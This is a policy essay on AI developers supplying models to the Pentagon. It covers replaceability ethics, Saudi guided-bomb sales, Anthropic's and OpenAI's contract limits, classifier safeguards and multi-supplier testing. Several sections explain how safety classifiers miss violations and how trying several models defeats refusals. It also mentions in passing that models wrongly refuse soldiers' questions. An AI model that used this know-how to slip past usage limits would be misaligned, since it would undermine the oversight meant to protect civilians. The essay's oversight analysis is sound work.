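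The example of the bandits stealing beans doesn't fully refute the argument about replacement. If a 101st bandit is waiting to take the place of anyone who drops out, the villagers lose just as many beans. Refusing can then do good only indirectly, for example by persuading the other bandits to stop.

Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), describes a case in which someone worse would take the job a person refuses. George, a chemist with poor health and a family to support, opposes chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague can get him a job researching it, and says that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. George could slow the work down by accepting. A developer makes the same argument when it supplies a careful model to keep a military from using a careless one.

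Bernard Williams doubts that George should accept. He argues that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that George can't be expected to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful. He would lose his integrity if he did. But integrity doesn't always outweigh the consequences. In a second example, a captain is about to shoot 20 people and offers to free the rest if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, though he denies this is obvious.

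A company is not much like George, because its shareholders and staff have differing commitments, and the civilians who might die because of a worse model never agreed to risk their lives for the company's principles. The argument applies better to individual employees. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal even though the company could replace her.

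How far replaceability excuses a supplier depends on the task. Other companies readily replaced Claude for ordinary work, but that doesn't show that any of them would supply a working model for lethal autonomous weapons. For the excuse to hold fully, the replacement must also cause as much harm, as soon. If supplying a model would cause 100 units of harm, and there is a 90% chance that a rival would otherwise cause the same harm, supplying it still adds 10 units on average. And some acts seem wrong even when replacement is certain. Few people would excuse a company for selling poison gas to a government planning a massacre on the grounds that a competitor would have sold the same gas.

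### Guided bombs for Saudi Arabia

Arms sales are a test of the claim that withholding a more accurate tool leads to more deaths. On 8 October 2016 the Saudi-led coalition bombed a funeral in Sanaa, Yemen, and killed about 140 people. In December the Obama administration suspended a planned sale to Saudi Arabia of about 16,000 kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, worth about $350 million. An official told Reuters that the reason was "systemic, endemic" problems in how the Saudis chose targets. Supporters of such sales replied that the coalition would keep bombing with less accurate weapons and kill more civilians. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made a broader version of this argument in March 2018, when he told Congress that restricting US military support could increase civilian casualties.

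The suspension was too small to test the claim properly. American tankers kept refueling coalition aircraft, Britain kept supplying guided bombs, and the Saudis still had stocks from earlier purchases, including a $1.29 billion sale that Washington approved in 2015. The Trump administration revived the suspended sale within about six months, and in June 2017 the Senate voted 53–47 against blocking it. There is no good evidence that the pause forced the coalition to use unguided bombs, so a change in civilian deaths during those months would not show how unguided bombs would have affected them.

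Individual strikes are more informative. In two of them, guided American bombs killed many civilians because they hit what the crews aimed at. Human Rights Watch identified the remains of a laser-guided bomb at the funeral hall. In August 2018 another guided bomb hit a school bus in northern Yemen and killed dozens of children.

Guided bombs reduce the harm from misses but increase the harm from choosing the wrong target. To use invented numbers, suppose guided bombs hit their targets 90% of the time and unguided ones 50%. Each miss kills one civilian, each hit on a target chosen by mistake kills ten, and hits on military targets kill no civilians. The table shows the civilian deaths from 100 strikes.

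| Strikes aimed at the wrong target | Deaths with guided bombs | Deaths with unguided bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 190 | 150 |

If an air force makes the same number of strikes with either weapon, the harm-reduction argument therefore holds only for a careful air force. But crews with unguided bombs might drop more of them to be sure of destroying a target, or might avoid targets in crowded areas. Similarly, a more accurate model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but it could also help a headquarters with an outdated target list strike the wrong buildings faster.

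The suspension may have given Washington some bargaining power. As the Senate prepared to vote in June 2017, Saudi Arabia agreed to buy about $750 million of American training, partly to reduce civilian casualties. The school bus strike came 14 months later, so the training had not solved the problem, though it may have prevented other mistakes.

US officials did not collect the evidence that could settle the matter. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Defense and State Departments had not fully determined how much US military support contributed to civilian harm in Yemen.

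## Arrangements between full supply and refusal

In 2017, Saudi Arabia agreed to buy American training, through which the United States tried to change how the Saudis used the bombs it was still supplying. AI developers and governments have similar options. Some lower F, the expected harm if the user gets the frontier model, by blocking the model's worst uses. Others lower S, the expected harm if the user gets a substitute, by making sure someone tests the substitute before users depend on it. Verified access for cyber defenders is one such arrangement, and the Pentagon's suppliers have tried several others.

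### Limits on named uses

A developer can supply a model for everything except a few uses named in the contract. If the buyer complies, F no longer includes the harm from those uses, and the user keeps the model for all its other work. Anthropic and OpenAI both took this approach with the Pentagon but worded their limits differently. The table compares Anthropic's limits with the terms OpenAI agreed to on 27 February 2026 and the additions it announced on 2 March.

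| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI, 27 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing law | Also no intentional domestic surveillance or "deliberate tracking", including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | No published change |
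| High-stakes automated decisions | No separate limit | None where law or policy requires a person's approval | No published change |
| Work for the National Security Agency and similar agencies | Allowed foreign intelligence analysis | No published exclusion | Requires a new agreement |

A use could be lawful and still break Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's agreement permits "all lawful purposes" and defines most of its exceptions by existing law and policy. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that this leaves the government to interpret the limits. If the Pentagon concludes that its policy doesn't require human control of a particular weapon, the clause on autonomous weapons doesn't cover that weapon. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes can't loosen it. Tillipman replies that outsiders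 can't judge this without the full text.

OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International in May that its agreement bars any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". This is broader than the published clause, which includes a qualification about law and policy. The unpublished parts of the contract may contain the broader ban.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording of the March additions but had not yet formally signed them. Laperruque's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) objects to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

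The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. On that view, searching the purchased records for everyone who visited a certain mosque would not be surveillance. The new clause mentions the "use" of purchased data, which supports a stricter reading, but *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI* points out that the clause has no comparable wording for data from other sources.

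Excluding the intelligence agencies is a clearer limit because it depends on who the user is, not on what the user intends. But Laperruque asks what would stop an excluded agency from having another part of the department run a search for it.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Better wording of the limit would therefore not have let the company check whether the department was complying. On a classified network, a limit like this relies on the buyer to report its own breaches.

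### Safeguards, hosting and cleared staff

OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, because its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that it controls and updates, and because engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. The software includes classifiers, which sort requests into acceptable and suspicious ones.

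The main advantage of a classifier over a legal remedy is that it can act before the model answers. It could block an analyst's request for profiles of everyone who attended a protest, for example. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that disputes a use must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. The Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly of a more flexible type, in which the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI can terminate its contract if the government breaks it, but that wouldn't undo a search the analyst had already run.

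A classifier has access to the request but not always to its purpose. For example, a table of phone locations may not show whether the phones' owners are American. Rare violations are also hard to find among ordinary work. Suppose ten of a million daily requests break the contract. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests would flag nine violations and about 1,000 legitimate requests. Blocking them all would disrupt a lot of legitimate work. If cleared staff review them instead, they have to read about 1,000 conversations to find nine violations, and they may not have permission to see the programmes concerned.

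OpenAI argues that cloud hosting also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to keep working after it loses its connection, but a weapon with a reliable link could still take instructions from a model in a data centre. Cloud hosting also rules out harmless uses at sea or on patrol, where users may turn to a much weaker local model instead.

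Cleared staff can notice things that software misses, but their roles can conflict. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. A 27 February amendment lets OpenAI send engineers to combatant commands to help staff use its system. OpenAI told Amnesty that embedded staff would also provide oversight, so the same people could have to help a commander use the model and report that commander for misusing it. Altman has told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", according to Tillipman.

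The government redacted the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The released documents about xAI and Google contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may have one.

The contract's promise of "all lawful purposes" could also conflict with the safeguards. Tillipman asks which would prevail if the safeguards blocked a lawful request. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of the released documents contained a request to OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the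 document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

Asking for few refusals is reasonable in itself, since models wrongly refuse many questions from soldiers. But reducing refusals could also weaken the ones that enforce OpenAI's limits. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. OpenAI's safeguards will therefore last only while the Pentagon values its models enough to tolerate the restrictions.

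### Several suppliers at once

Vincent reports that Emil Michael argued against depending on one model because the leading model changes every month or even every week, and because models have different strengths "depending on the mission". A department with three approved models can use whichever suits the task and switch at once if it loses access to one, so its users spend less time without AI.

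According to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the Pentagon has since done this on GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini and had 1.7 million users when it added ChatGPT and Grok.

Each additional model needs its own testing. Suppose an office has 20 workflows, and each developer releases a new version every two months. Testing every version on every workflow takes 120 tests a year with one developer and 360 with three. If the budget stays the same, each model gets less testing. Splitting 3,000 test prompts evenly among three models instead of using them all on one lowers the chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 1,000 prompts in any given model from 95% to 63%.

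Staff also have to learn how each model fails. One official told Vincent that team members had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office, partly to make them practise. Staff who divide that practice among three models will learn each one's faults more slowly. Training was already uneven when there was only one model, and some staff learned of GenAI.mil from a pop-up.

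Having several models also makes refusals less effective. If each of three models independently refuses 90% of harmful requests, a user who tries all three gets an answer 27% of the time instead of 10%. An office could limit this by applying the same rules and keeping one log across all its models.

A second model can check the first one's work, but the two won't always fail independently. If both read the same outdated database, both may list a school as a military site. Many attacks that hijack one model also work on others.

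### An orderly handover

If a developer or buyer ends a contract, they can reduce the harm by running the old and new models side by side. Staff give both models the same tasks but act only on the old one's answers until the new one passes. They also retest every prompt, agent and connection they built around the old model. ASIS, an association of security professionals, cites a Defense One warning that replacing Claude would require the military to re-examine how it shares data in real time with intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. A test inside one office would miss such problems.

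Suppose analysts have 1,000 archived reports and know the correct reading of each. The old model misreads 20 of them and the new one 28, including 12 that both misread. That leaves eight that only the old model misread and 16 that only the new one did. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the analysts can't yet be confident that the new model is worse. If the proportions were the same over 3,000 reports, the chance would be below 1%. Staff can also train on the reports that only the new model misread, to learn which of its mistakes they aren't used to looking for.

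The Pentagon did part of this in 2026. It kept Claude in use while it tried other models, and Amodei had offered to keep supplying Claude "for as long as required". But the department set a 180-day deadline instead of a standard for the replacement to meet. A deadline can force a switch to a model that isn't ready. Without one, though, staff who prefer the old model can keep finding reasons to fail the new one. An office could agree on the pass mark in advance and let someone who doesn't use either model judge the results.

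A good handover lowers S, so it also makes refusal less harmful. In the earlier example, preventing the mistakes people make while learning a new model would raise the first year's break-even probability from 0.5 back to 0.6. A developer that expects to refuse some future use can therefore reduce that harm by putting a handover plan in its first contract.

### Common tests before use

If the Pentagon gave every supplier's model the same tests, it would know how a substitute compared before it needed one. Congress ordered it to develop such tests in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reproduces the relevant part of the annual defence act, which sets four deadlines:

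| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team under its chief AI officer |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on different AI applications |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete a standard framework for assessing models |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all "major" AI systems with it |

The framework must include performance standards, testing and documentation requirements, security rules and intervals for validating models. It must also let the department use other agencies' assessments, so the department could use CAISI's hijacking tests.

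A system is "major" only if it has at least 500 users in the department a year, supports military operations or other departmental functions, and is part of or materially affects an important information system. Maven clearly has enough users. A targeting tool for 300 specialists would not qualify, even if its mistakes could kill many people.

Section 1533 doesn't require a system to pass its assessment, or specify what happens if it fails. It also doesn't specify whether the department must repeat the assessment when a supplier replaces the model inside a system. Congress's defence committees receive briefings on progress, but nothing requires the department to publish results. The department replaced Claude before the framework was due, and could wait until 2028 to finish assessing the systems that now use other models.

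The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which OpenAI's contract cites, requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before deployment, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that summarises intelligence for a planner. Section 1532 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) bans DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Waivers are possible case by case for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The ban removes some poor substitutes from the Pentagon's options but not from other countries'. Section 1512 orders a department-wide AI security policy and required a report on threats by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

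But in his January memo, Hegseth judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". A department that believes this will be reluctant to let testing delay a model.

Congress was considering further rules in October 2026. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require suppliers with AI deals worth $100 million or more to report security incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it significant, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. These reports could reveal faults that appear after a model has passed its tests. But they depend on the companies' honesty, and Khlaaf told The Intercept that letting developers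 assess their own risks is a conflict of interest.

The annual defence bill for 2027 was also unfinished. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

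### A supplier's veto

The Pentagon objects to some of these arrangements in principle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, says a company is free to decline military business but can't reasonably expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who wages war badly, but not a chief executive. If eight suppliers each set their own rules, a commander whose plan depends on three models has to understand three sets of restrictions.

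Even specialists find those rules hard to interpret. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans" only seems simple.

Anthropic's limits were weaker than a veto, because the company couldn't stop an operation and the Pentagon could use another tool for the two excluded purposes. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to a veto, since software that OpenAI controls can block a request during a mission. Yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and excluded Anthropic. Tillipman thinks the department preferred OpenAI's terms because they let the government decide what they mean. The California court attributed the exclusion to retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

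The D.C. Circuit's ruling could discourage suppliers from making their limits effective. In a passage that CCIA quotes, Judge Henderson warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply-chain risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable. On that reading, a company that can't enforce its limits would be less likely to be excluded.

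A buyer and developer could reduce the danger of a mid-mission refusal without giving up the safeguards by agreeing on what the model will refuse, testing it before deployment, and requiring the developer to give notice before updating a classifier. In urgent cases, a named officer could override a block, and an inspector would later review a record of the override. This would keep the decision with the government, but a determined official could use the override to do what the limit was meant to prevent.

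### Conditions as cover

Critics worry that conditions make an unacceptable use look acceptable. Laperruque warns of systems that keep a "human in loop in name only". He cites Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute reviewing each target it generated. One operator described their role as a "stamp of approval". A contract that required only a person's approval would allow this kind of review.

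OpenAI argued in a letter to Amnesty that AI's use in conflict is "increasingly unavoidable", so the relevant question is how to reduce the harm. That argument works only if the conditions on supply do reduce harm. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that the contracts raise doubts about the companies' supposed limits because they show how closely developers work with the military.

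In the earlier surveillance example, F was 30, including 10 units of harm from surveillance, S was 34 and N was 5. Suppose the developer believes its safeguards will stop 80% of the surveillance harm, which would lower F to 22. If the substitution probability is 0.7, withholding the model has an expected harm of 25.3, so the developer supplies it. If the safeguards stop only 10% of the surveillance harm, F is 29, and the developer has chosen the option with the higher expected harm because it overestimated its safeguards.

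A tester with the right clearances could measure this by mixing realistic forbidden requests into the system's ordinary work and counting how many it blocks. The tester would need to be independent of the developer and the commanders who use the model, since both have reasons to want a good result.
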